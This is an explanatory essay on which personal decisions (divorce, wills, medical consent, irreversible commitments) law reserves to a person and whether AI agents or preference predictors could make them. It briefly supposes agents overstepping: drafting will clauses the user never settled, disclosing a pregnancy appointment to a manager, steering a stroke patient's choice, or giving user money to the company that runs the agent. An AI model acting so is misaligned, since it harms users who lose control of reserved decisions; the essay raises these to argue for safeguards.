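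A minority of courts now let guardians seek a divorce on a person's behalf. The Connecticut case of Donald Luster, the father with Alzheimer's disease, began when his wife Gloria filed for a legal separation. His daughters, who were his guardians, counterclaimed for divorce because they suspected her of abusing him financially and emotionally. Gloria argued that guardians with this power could end marriages for money or out of personal dislike. In 2011 the appeal court let the daughters proceed because it was more concerned that, without this power, nobody would represent Donald's interests and potential abuse would go unaddressed.

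An Arizona court had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Peggy Ruvalcaba suffered a serious head injury when she fell from a horse, and her mother, as guardian, accused Peggy's husband of hitting her and threatening to take their child to Mexico. The court noted that guardians could already make medical decisions and warned that a ban on divorce would leave room for abuse.

In *Karbin v. Karbin* (2012), the Illinois Supreme Court relied on changes in divorce law. Under the old rules, a spouse had to prove an injury such as cruelty or adultery, so it made some sense to ask whether that spouse felt injured. Illinois had since dropped that requirement. The court no longer saw how divorce differed in kind from other deeply personal decisions that guardians already made, such as refusing life support.

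The newer cases have the better argument where a ward faces abuse. The reason given in *Worthy*, that nobody can know what the ward wants, is also weaker than it was. In 1994, a New Mexico court took into account that a ward had wanted a divorce before she lost capacity. An agent with years of a ward's messages might supply much better evidence of such a wish than a relative's memory. But wanting a divorce is not the same as deciding to get one, and a court would still have to determine whether the ward had been serious or merely angry one evening.

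None of this supports letting an agent decide whether a capable user should divorce, even if she wants it to. *Karbin* compares divorce with refusing life support, which a capable patient also decides for herself. The trend is to reserve the decision to divorce to the spouse only while she is capable of making it.

The formalities of divorce protect a capable user less than those of marriage. In England and Wales, one spouse can apply online without giving a reason, and an undisputed case normally needs no hearing. An agent with the right password could complete the forms. The main safeguard is a wait of at least 20 weeks before the applicant can ask for a conditional order, the second-to-last stage, but this helps only if the user knows that the application has been made.

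In 2023, staff at a London law firm opened the wrong file in the court's online system and applied for a final divorce order for a client who had begun divorce proceedings but had not asked for the final order. The system granted it 21 minutes later. In *Williams v Williams* (2024), the High Court refused to set the order aside, largely because people need to be able to rely on a final divorce. If an agent submitted the same form by mistake, its user might well get the same result.

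### Who may make a will

The Arkansas court that upheld Joe Garrett's will said that only the testator may decide "who, what, when, and how one's property is to be distributed upon death". This list helps distinguish a messenger from a decision-maker. Joe's brother Larry was a messenger if Joe had made these decisions and Larry merely repeated them to the lawyer.

Joni Hart, the daughter who challenged the will, had reason to be suspicious. It put Joe's property into a trust, with Larry as one of the two trustees, and left her only two per cent after the death of Joe's wife. But Joni had seen her father only a handful of times since 1969, and the court found that Larry had been no more than a "conduit or messenger". A person who passes on instructions can have a personal stake in them without having made the decisions, though the stake is a good reason to check what he passed on.

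The same test works for an AI agent, but it is more complicated to apply. Joe gave Larry messages to deliver, whereas an agent may find its answers in things the user wrote to other people for other reasons. A woman who told her brother in 2019 that he could have her car "when I'm gone" may have been joking, offering comfort, or making a plan.

Boni-Saenz finds the ban on delegated wills hard to justify. An American guardian who manages a ward's property can sell or spend it while the ward is alive, which probably affects the ward more than what happens to it after death. People can also delegate much of the same power through arrangements such as trusts, which serve some of the same purposes as a will. He doubts that the ban protects the will as a last personal statement, because most people sign standard forms with little in their own words.

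A better defence of the ban than expression is that a will takes effect when the one person who could correct it is dead. A principal can complain if her attorney sells her car for too little, but not if her attorney wrote the wrong name in her will. Until she dies, though, the will is easy to change, and usually nobody else has a claim to her personal attention. Under the two questions for reserving a decision, the case for wills is therefore weaker than the case for marriage, and a conditional reservation looks about right.

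In English law, the Mental Capacity Act lets the Court of Protection have a will, called a statutory will, made for an adult who lacks the capacity to make one. The court must act in the person's best interests and consider their past and present wishes, particularly anything relevant they wrote while they had capacity. It cannot delegate the task to a deputy, the person it appoints to manage someone's affairs. The will still has to be executed formally: an authorised person signs the testator's name and their own, two witnesses sign, and the court adds its seal. These formalities provide evidence and mark the document as a will, as they usually do, and the hearing ensures that the decision is made with caution.

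An agent's archive could be very useful in such a hearing. If the woman who had meant for ten years to leave her house to her partner survived a stroke but lost capacity, the English court could consider her messages and order a will in his favour. An unsigned draft her agent had prepared would be harder to assess, because it shows what the agent concluded from her messages. The messages themselves are better evidence.

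Before 1998, the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on estates for American states, let courts do almost everything with a ward's property except make a will. A 1998 revision allowed conservators, the guardians who manage property, to write or change a ward's will with a court's approval. Boni-Saenz found in 2013 that only five states had adopted this change.

### Electronic wills and AI drafting

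Common-law countries have much the same basic rule for an ordinary will. It must be in writing, and the testator must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in the presence of two witnesses, who then sign as well. In England, another person may sign for the testator in their presence and at their direction, and the American model code has a similar provision. This allows someone with paralysed hands to make a will. The helper makes no decisions about the will and must sign while the testator is there to object.

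Electronic wills replace paper but keep these steps. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019, another American model law, requires a record that people can read as text, so a video alone isn't enough. The testator and two witnesses sign electronically, and a state may let the witnesses attend by video link. *The Four Functions of Will Formalities*, from willstrustsestates.info, reports that the official commentary aims to preserve all four functions and credits Fuller with the function of marking the act as legal, the third in the table.

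Several US states, including Utah, Colorado and Washington, have adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Wills Act. Others, such as Nevada and Florida, wrote their own statutes. In England and Wales, a will must still be signed on paper, although the Law Commission recommended in May 2025 that Parliament allow electronic wills.

Signing on a screen preserves evidence well, since software can record who signed and when, but it is less clear that it makes people careful. People click through terms and conditions every day, and they may give a will that looks like another consent screen the same attention. The risk is worse if a user has given an agent her signing credentials, because the agent could then sign for her. The two witnesses are the safeguard against this. They have to see or hear the testator, either in the room or on a screen, and if they do their job they will notice that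 she isn't there.

Some jurisdictions relax the formal requirements for wills. Many American states accept a handwritten will without witnesses. A smaller number apply a harmless-error rule, under which a court may accept a document that breaks the rules if the evidence clearly shows that the dead person meant it as a will. In 2017, a court in Queensland even accepted an unsent text message as a man's will. The Zwolle court had no similar power to excuse the missing declaration.

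Excusing mistakes in paperwork helps people who made a choice but recorded it incorrectly. It becomes risky when an agent writes the documents. The man in Queensland had at least typed the message himself, whereas an agent may leave five polished drafts of a will in its user's files that she has never read. If a court treated one as her will because it matched her messages, the agent's prediction of what she wanted would replace her decision. Courts can avoid this by asking for evidence that she adopted the document, not just that it sounds like her.

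Companies already sell online wills, and some are adding agents. Customers usually answer questions about their family and property, then receive a completed template with instructions for signing it. *Trust & Will CEO Bets Big on AI Agents, Warns of Misuse* (Burgess, 2026) reports that Trust & Will, an American company, is investing heavily in AI agents. But its chief executive, Cody Barbo, told the interviewer, "I genuinely do worry about the predatory opportunities."

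Even if an AI agent drafts a will, the user has to sign it, and two people have to witness it unless local law waives this requirement. An AI system cannot be a witness. Beneficiaries are also a poor choice. In England, a witness who stands to inherit normally loses the gift, though the rest of the will remains valid.

### A will drafted from ten years of messages

The case of the woman with the unmarried partner can show what these rules leave out. Suppose she owns a house worth $400,000 and has $100,000 in savings. She tells her agent to "do my will, you know what I want". The agent reads ten years of her messages and drafts a four-page will.

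| Clause | Where the agent got it | What she had settled |
|---|---|---|
| The house goes to her partner | Dozens of messages over ten years | Everything that matters |
| Her niece gets a tenth of the savings, $10,000 | One message about leaving her "something" | That the niece should benefit, but not by how much |
| Her brother gets the other $90,000 | No message; he is her closest relative | Nothing |
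| If her partner dies first, her brother gets the house | A common kind of substitute clause | Nothing |
| Her partner is the executor, who carries out the will | The agent's own judgment | Nothing |

She reads the first page, sees that her partner gets the house and is relieved. Two neighbours come round, watch her sign and add their own names. The whole thing takes ten minutes.

The will is almost certainly valid. A court would check that it is in writing and that she and both witnesses signed properly. If her brother or anyone else contested it, the court could also consider whether she had capacity, whether she knew and approved its contents, and whether anyone had deceived or unduly influenced her. When a capable adult has signed in the proper form, courts generally presume that all was in order unless the challenger gives some reason to doubt it. Judges look more closely when the person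 who drafted a will also inherits under it, but that does not apply here because her agent inherits nothing.

A court would not routinely ask whether she had read pages two to four, which clauses came from her messages or what else the agent had considered. The neighbours who witnessed the will couldn't answer these questions, because witnesses confirm the signature and need not know the contents.

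Under the Garrett test, the agent relayed her decision about the house but made most of the other decisions itself. She settled four-fifths of her estate by value herself. But if her partner dies before her and she never revises the will, clauses she has never considered give her brother the house and $90,000, a total of $490,000 out of $500,000. She and her brother may have been estranged for years without her ever putting it in writing.

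A lawyer's standard form could have contained the same substitute clause, and many clients sign those forms without reading them. But a careful lawyer would have asked her who should get the house if her partner died first. Her answer would have settled the point, and the lawyer would have kept a note of it on file. An agent can ask the same question at any hour and at almost no cost. The law of wills doesn't require it to, and the will is equally valid if the agent doesn't ask.

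## Consent to medical treatment

A doctor who wants to operate on a patient must first explain the main risks and wait for her answer. The decision is reserved for the patient only while she is able to make it. After that, someone else has to decide, sometimes within the hour if treatment is urgent. Researchers are trying to build software that predicts what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen.

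### How the decision passes to someone else

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Health Care* (2026) is a bill that would adopt an amended version of the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a 2023 model law for American states. Suppose the woman with the unmarried partner and the brother lives under such a law. She has a stroke, and her doctors want to know whether to insert a feeding tube.

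1. The doctors presume that she has capacity. She has it for this decision if she understands what the tube would do, including its main risks and benefits, and can communicate a choice, with help if necessary.
2. Only a physician, a psychologist or a specialist psychiatric nurse who has examined her can find that she lacks capacity. Her relatives, her partner and her surrogate may not make the finding, whatever their profession. Her doctors must tell her about it, and she can challenge it in court.
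3. If she lacks capacity, the doctors look for an advance directive, a document in which a person gives instructions about future treatment, appoints someone to decide, or does both.
4. If she appointed someone, that person decides whatever her instructions leave open.
5. If she appointed nobody, she may still be able to choose someone from her hospital bed. For that she only has to recognise the person and understand roughly how the two of them are related.
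6. Otherwise her family and close friends try to agree on a default surrogate. If her partner and her brother cannot agree, either may ask a court for guardianship.

The surrogate must follow the patient's instructions and any wishes of the patient that the surrogate knows of or can reasonably discover. If there are none, the surrogate decides in the patient's best interests and gives most weight to what the patient is communicating now, including by gesture. The surrogate's power ends if the patient recovers capacity.

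This sequence applies often. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key decision is due.

A surrogate appointed by a patient may not consent to treatment while the patient still can, and an AI agent with the password to her hospital account has no better claim. But the bill defines a health care decision broadly enough to include choosing a doctor, which an agent does whenever it books the first available dermatologist. Few patients would mind that, and the reasons for reserving a decision such as whether to have an operation don't apply to booking an appointment.

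### Treatments that surrogates cannot authorise

Some laws bar even a surrogate from consenting to particular treatments. In Queensland, these include sterilisation and electroconvulsive therapy, which are classed as special health matters. Under the Hawaii bill, an appointed or default surrogate cannot agree to a voluntary stay in a psychiatric facility unless the patient's directive specifically allows it, and then for no more than thirty days.

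The bill also protects people with long-term disabilities who routinely depend on a ventilator or on artificial nutrition or hydration. If a man has used a ventilator for eleven years without objecting, his surrogate can have it withdrawn only if he no longer needs it to stay alive and well, he expressly authorised the withdrawal, or his health has collapsed with no prospect of recovery and he has given no sign of wanting to continue. Those eleven years are much better evidence of his wishes than a prediction based on what the general public says about ventilators, which could easily be wrong because most people have never lived with one.

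Patients can also restrict their own later choices. Under the bill's "Ulysses clause," someone with a recurring psychiatric illness can direct that she may not revoke her mental health directive during an episode she has described in advance. Two witnesses must be in the room when she signs, whereas an ordinary health care power of attorney needs only one, who can attend by video or telephone. The stricter rule makes sense because doctors may later rely on the directive while the patient is telling them to stop.

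### Whether an AI system could be the surrogate

Under the Hawaii bill, no AI system can be a patient's agent, default surrogate or guardian. An agent, whom the patient appoints, and a default surrogate must each be "an individual", which the bill defines as an adult or an emancipated minor. A guardian need only be a "person", which includes companies but not software.

Patients may be able to get around this. The bill lets them leave instructions about how a decision "will be made and communicated", and surrogates and doctors must generally follow a patient's instructions. A patient could write, "Ask my AI what I would want, and do that." Her sister would then be the legal surrogate but would only pass on the AI's answer. A court might hold that such an instruction doesn't say what treatment the patient wants and only names a decision-maker whom the statute excludes. That seems the better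 reading, but the text does not require it.

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, discusses "roboagents", chatbots that a patient authorises to make medical decisions once she has lost capacity. It describes two models, a personal AI companion and a chatbot not trained on the patient's values. It examines what each would mean for autonomy, bias, consent, the family's trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for clarity about the legal status of roboagents.

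An AI companion that has talked with a patient for years could at least try to exercise substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would. A chatbot that knows nothing about her can only apply general views about what is good for patients, as a stranger would. It is hard to see why she would prefer it to a doctor, though she might if she had no family or distrusted the family she had.

### How accurate human surrogates are

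The usual reason for asking relatives is that they know the patient. To test how well they do, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

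*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that surrogates wrongly predict a patient's wishes between a third and a half of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a study in which surrogates were right only a little over half the time about whether a patient would join a research project. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy for patients with dementia ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

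Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure agreement. A study of hypothetical strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, correctly reports both that 200 surrogates agreed with their patients 76.5% of the time and that this agreement was poor. The table, calculated from the study's figures, compares the surrogates with someone who knows nothing about the individual patient and always gives the answer most patients gave.

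| Choice put to the patient | Surrogates right | Always giving the most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| An adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug. Randomly matched pairs would have agreed 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of the time. The real pairs agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

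When nearly all patients want the same thing, kappa can be low even if surrogates usually predict their choices correctly. If a son says his mother would want the drug because anybody would, he is not ignorant of her wishes. But when the patients were divided, as they were over the adaptive trial, the surrogates' predictions were about as accurate as chance.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a simple rule. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. In scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Knowing the patient personally gave the surrogates no advantage over the rule, although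 the scenarios were relatively easy and many were about coma and resuscitation.

Surrogates may predict wrongly because they answer for themselves. *Research Advance Directives* describes a study in which 62.5% of surrogates made judgments that reflected their own wishes for the patient, not the patient's preferences. Surrogates may also imagine the illness differently than the patient does. In an experiment that Clayton and colleagues include, which had only 14 patient-surrogate pairs, every surrogate who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description.

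Evidence is mixed on whether talking things over beforehand helps. Two studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found that it helped, but later work with 2,750 couples did not. *I Wish I Knew* notes that these conversations seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to admit they don't know, which is of little benefit if they are no more accurate. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, reviewed 25 studies and agreed that surrogates predict poorly, but warned that the methods were inconsistent and the results might not generalise.

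Patients also change their minds, so even a flawless record of what someone said five years ago will sometimes be wrong about what they want today. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care stayed the same over time. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, refused a transplant in 2008, later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind.

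### The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

These results have encouraged philosophers and doctors to look for a better predictor. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. It would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then estimate what a patient wants from the answers of people who share traits with her, such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, however well her demographic group predicts them.

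The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a reply to that objection. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea, which several of them had put forward earlier. It would work roughly as follows:

- The inputs are things the patient wrote or that others recorded about her, such as emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. She could add answers to hypothetical treatment choices while she was well, and say which sources should count for more.
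- Developers then fine-tune a large language model on this material, which means continuing its training so that its answers come to resemble hers. Earp and colleagues compare the result to a "digital psychological twin".
- When she can no longer decide, somebody describes her situation to the model and asks what she would choose. The output is a prediction, such as that she would refuse the feeding tube.

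Earp and colleagues intend the P4 to support a human surrogate, but how much it would leave to the surrogate depends on the rules for its use. Rid and Wendler considered three options for their original predictor. As a discussion aid, it gives advice. As a weak default, its prediction takes effect unless the surrogate objects, so if an exhausted daughter says nothing, the prediction determines the treatment. As a strong default, its prediction stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Other authors have proposed giving an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to make decisions for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

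Nobody had finished and tested a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) by April 2026, but a simpler predictor exists. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on information usually found in medical records, and one on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate. Earp and colleagues point out that the developers included Starke and Jox, who had doubted that anyone could soon make a P4 work.

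That result is encouraging for predictors, but the stroke table is a reason not to read too much into a percentage. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers yes is right 65% of the time. The survey also asked only a single yes-or-no question, and the people answering were well enough to take a survey.

A P4's predictions would be much harder to check in real use, because the patient cannot confirm them. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so researchers should test every method on people who can still answer and use whichever does best. They also admit that language models can give different predictions when someone rewords the question.

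Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine and partly because of cultural differences. A model trained on those orders would learn the pattern but not which reason applied to a given patient.

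Patients seem fairly keen on preference predictors. In a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident, nearly 79% wanted a predictor to play a part in the decision, and 15% did not (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). Relatives are more guarded. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea, but a recurring view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

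### Whether a predictor is unnecessary or unhelpful

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that, however good the technology becomes, the P4 cannot give the answer its designers want, one that is both accurate and based on the patient's own values. Her argument depends on what evidence of those values the patient left.

If the woman with the stroke once wrote to her partner, "After what happened to Dad, never let them put a tube in me," the partner can read that message and doesn't need the P4. The P4's prediction would also be worse evidence of her wishes than the message, because fine-tuning discards who she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking.

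If the patient wrote nothing that bears on the question, the P4 will still produce an answer in her style, using patterns its base model learned from millions of other people. Even if the answer is right, it is inferred from other people's preferences, which is why critics rejected the demographic predictor. Her family may not be able to tell, and may believe the answer reflects her own views.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant passages and show them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide.

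Earp and colleagues, who defend the P4, had answered part of this a month before Marchegiani published. They accept that often no record settles the question, and propose looking for the best available approximation and comparing methods by experiment. They cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes about 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani objects that the model in that study could consult the interview when making its predictions. A P4 would have to rely on what its parameters retained from fine-tuning, and she expects that to work less well.

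Marchegiani's dilemma is strongest at its two extremes, but most people leave evidence that falls in between. The woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes but still have written two hundred messages about independence, her faith, her father's last year and how much she hates hospitals. Marchegiani counts such material as relevant and would retrieve it. Somebody then has to infer an answer from it, and the evidence on surrogates suggests that relatives are not very good at this. The dilemma does not settle whether a model would do better with the same messages, which is an empirical question. A sensible tool might show the family the passages first and offer a prediction only if they asked for one.

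Funer and Hempeler object that even a correct prediction is only evidence of what a patient would have decided, whereas an advance directive is a decision she made. They therefore rank directives and other wishes a patient has deliberately expressed above any inference about her, and Earp and colleagues accept that ranking. The objection does not count against using predictors for patients who left no directive, but it suggests that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write one as into building predictors.

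Some commentators have suggested using a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) to draft an advance directive while the patient is well, which she could then correct and approve. If she reads the draft carefully, approving it makes the predicted choices her own, but if she signs it without careful reading, as many people do with wills, her doctors will treat a prediction as her instructions.

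### An experiment with trainable agents

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people train an agent to speak for them. It focused on advance care planning, in which people work out and record their wishes for future treatment. Fifteen people with an average age of 53 took part in four workshops. Each told an agent running on GPT-4o which daily activities and care goals mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

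The participants then worked through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation before the agent showed them its choice and reasons. They then said whether they agreed. The agent's instructions for the next round included their comments.

Before they saw the agent's answer, they had made the same choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. After seeing it, they switched to the agent's answer in nine of the other 19 cases, which raised agreement to 65 cases, or 87%.

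Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning worked as a kind of mirror, helping participants see what they cared about. People may also find it hard to resist fluent arguments based on their own stated values. Either way, asking people afterwards whether an agent understood them correctly is a poor test, because the agent has already influenced their answer. The participants' preferences were also not entirely settled to begin with, as nine of the 15 changed at least one stated preference during the session.

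Participants imagined four roles for such an agent: drawing out a person's values, teaching the person by simulating hard cases, acting as a legal proxy that defends the person's wishes against relatives, and acting as a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval. The last two roles had practical relevance because six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to be their proxy.

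For people in that position, the alternative to an AI system is often a doctor or court-appointed guardian who has never met them. A prediction based on their own messages could be an improvement. It is less clear that the system should have the authority to decide. Surrogates under the Hawaii bill owe the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, and relatives can challenge a default surrogate's decision in court. A human surrogate can also notice at the bedside if the patient pulls away from the tube.

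The case for a human surrogate rests on accountability and on what the family is owed. It does not depend on relatives being better at predicting what the patient would choose, and the evidence suggests that they may not be. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether patients care more about what is decided or about who decides. A patient who cares only about the decision can say so in her directive, and a surrogate who then gives the prediction great weight is respecting her wishes.

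### Supported decision-making

Supported decision-making tries to keep the patient involved in the decision, whereas everything so far has assumed that she no longer takes part. As Kerr and Gruben describe it in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, the patient freely chooses one or more supporters, often family and friends, who meet her regularly, explain the options and talk through the consequences. She makes the decision and remains legally responsible for it. Most adults already decide this way when they ask a knowledgeable friend about an operation or a car.

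Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives supported decision-making a basis in international law. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and obliges states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with support. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee would base the decision on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. Several governments disagree, including Canada, which reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

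The committee's position is hardest to apply to someone who is unconscious. Interpreting the will of a patient in a coma looks very much like substituted judgment, and a predictor could be used for either. The two do differ for people with mild dementia, an intellectual disability or a stroke that has affected their speech. The Irish judge refused to declare that AB lacked capacity to marry partly because nobody had explained marriage to him properly.

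Under the Hawaii bill, a patient has capacity if she understands the choice and can communicate a decision, even if she needs "technological assistance", supported decision-making or another reasonable accommodation to do so. Supporters must be persons, so an AI system cannot be one, but it could well count as technological assistance. The woman with the stroke might not follow a hurried explanation on a ward round but understand well when an agent explains the feeding tube in short sentences, shows her a picture, and goes over it again the next morning. She would then make the decision herself, rather than having it pass to her partner or her brother.

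Her agent could also steer her, as the nine changed answers in the workshops suggest, and a patient recovering from a stroke may be easier to persuade than a healthy volunteer. Before acting on her answer, the doctor can exclude the agent from the conversation and ask her to explain in her own words what the tube is for and why she does or doesn't want it.

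## Irreversible commitments

Many commitments outside medicine are as hard to undo as an operation. A person can give away her savings, guarantee her brother's debts or tell her family a secret, and an AI agent with her passwords could do any of these for her. No statute lists irreversible commitments as a class, so anyone who wants to reserve them for the user has to define them using rules that legislators and courts made for other purposes.

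### What can be undone

Engineers have begun sorting the actions of AI agents by whether anyone can reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, from R0 for actions that only read information to R4, which includes any message deliberately sent to an outsider. Restoring things exactly as they were has three requirements:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
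- The user can restore it without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An edit to a private document can meet all three conditions. A sent resignation letter fails the last two, because the employer has read it and would have to agree to take the employee back.

When an action can't be fully undone, compensation may still leave the person in an acceptable position. A tenant who pays to leave a lease early loses money but is free of the flat. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. By that definition, a lease with a $3,000 penalty for leaving early can be reversible for one tenant but irreversible for another who can't afford the penalty.

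Disclosure is the easiest irreversible act to overlook because it takes only one sentence. An agent that reschedules a meeting might tell the user's manager that the user has an antenatal appointment. Once the manager has read the message, deleting it does not undo the disclosure.

Undoing an action can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the copy was saved. Backing out of a home sale after the buyer has moved in creates the same problem. Reversal also tends to get harder with time.

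Even for software, people disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. The differences partly reflected assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Those assumptions would be even harder to settle for a resignation or a move abroad.

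### Commitments that bind later choices

Some commitments have little effect at first but limit a person's later choices. Someone who guarantees her brother's $200,000 business loan loses nothing on the day she signs, but if the business fails six years later, she may have to sell her house.

The extreme case is a contract to become a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to make choices that harm only themselves, but he agreed with the law's refusal to enforce this contract, writing that freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". He argued that we respect a person's voluntary choices out of concern for her liberty. If she sells herself, she gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting her choose.

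Mill applied his reasoning more widely, doubting that any commitment, except one about money, should leave people no freedom to withdraw. But he also thought that a person who has encouraged others to build their lives around a promise owes them something, even if the law should not always make her keep it. Modern courts treat employment similarly. They generally won't order an employee to keep working, though they may make her pay damages. California does not let employers enforce a contract for personal services for more than seven years.

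The argument applies almost directly to a user who gives an AI agent permanent control of her affairs and surrenders the power to dismiss it. Her consent is the only reason to respect the arrangement, but under it her later refusals would have no effect. A gambler who tells an agent to block betting sites for six months is in a different position because he gives up only one option for a limited time.

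The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected Mill's conclusion, writing in 1974 that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. But his view depends on the person's own consent, and an agent that infers consent from the user's emails has not obtained it. So even someone who agrees with Nozick has a reason to insist that people make their most binding commitments themselves.

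### Powers that need express permission

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an American model law of 2006, has a category between ordinary errands and reserved decisions. South Dakota Legislature's *HB 1237 adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a bill that reproduces the text, shows how it works. Under section 201, a human agent may do the following only if the power of attorney expressly says so:

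- make a gift
- create, change or end a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime
- create or change a right of survivorship, by which a co-owner takes property when the other owner dies
- create or change a beneficiary designation
- waive the principal's right to a survivor's annuity or retirement benefit
- refuse property that the principal would otherwise receive
- pass the agent's authority on to someone else, or exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary, meaning on another person's behalf

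A document does not grant these powers just by authorizing the agent to do everything the principal could do. But ordinary authority over real property lets the agent sell or mortgage the principal's house.

An introductory note to the Act, published by the Maine Legislature, describes the requirement as a safeguard for powers that could use up the principal's property or change her estate plan. The requirement evidently does not depend on the size of the transaction. If an agent sells a house at a fair price, the principal has the money instead, whereas a gift brings nothing back. Several of the other powers let the agent determine who gets her property after she dies, when she can no longer object. The reasoning about sales is weaker for a family home, because the money does not replace the place where she brought up her children.

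Under the Act, the friend whom the divorced man told to "sort out my insurance" could also renew, alter or cancel the policy if he had general authority over insurance. He could not name a new beneficiary unless the document specifically allowed it. In the old New York cases, courts treated that choice as too personal for anyone else to make. Requiring express permission seems better, because the man can change the beneficiary while he is alive.

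Section 201 also bars an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using these powers to benefit herself, unless the document says otherwise. A similar default for AI agents would stop an agent from giving its user's money to the company that runs it.

The Act does not cover AI agents, since it defines an agent as a person and a person as an individual or a legal entity. But a company could easily copy the idea, so that permission to "manage my money" excludes gifts until the user adds them. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, three Chinese government bodies issued opinions in May 2026 that propose something similar. They call for distinguishing decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may make alone. The opinions do not say which decisions belong in each group, but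 Section 201 would be a reasonable first draft of the group that needs authorisation.

Express permission shows that the user thought about a power, but not that she thought about each use of it. If she gives her agent permission in January to make charitable gifts, she has not chosen the charity that receives $5,000 in November. Requiring express permission therefore suits decisions that people may delegate but shouldn't delegate by accident. Revoking permission also has limits. Under the Act, an outsider who deals with an agent in good faith, before learning that the principal has revoked its authority, can usually hold the principal to the deal.

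### Time to cancel

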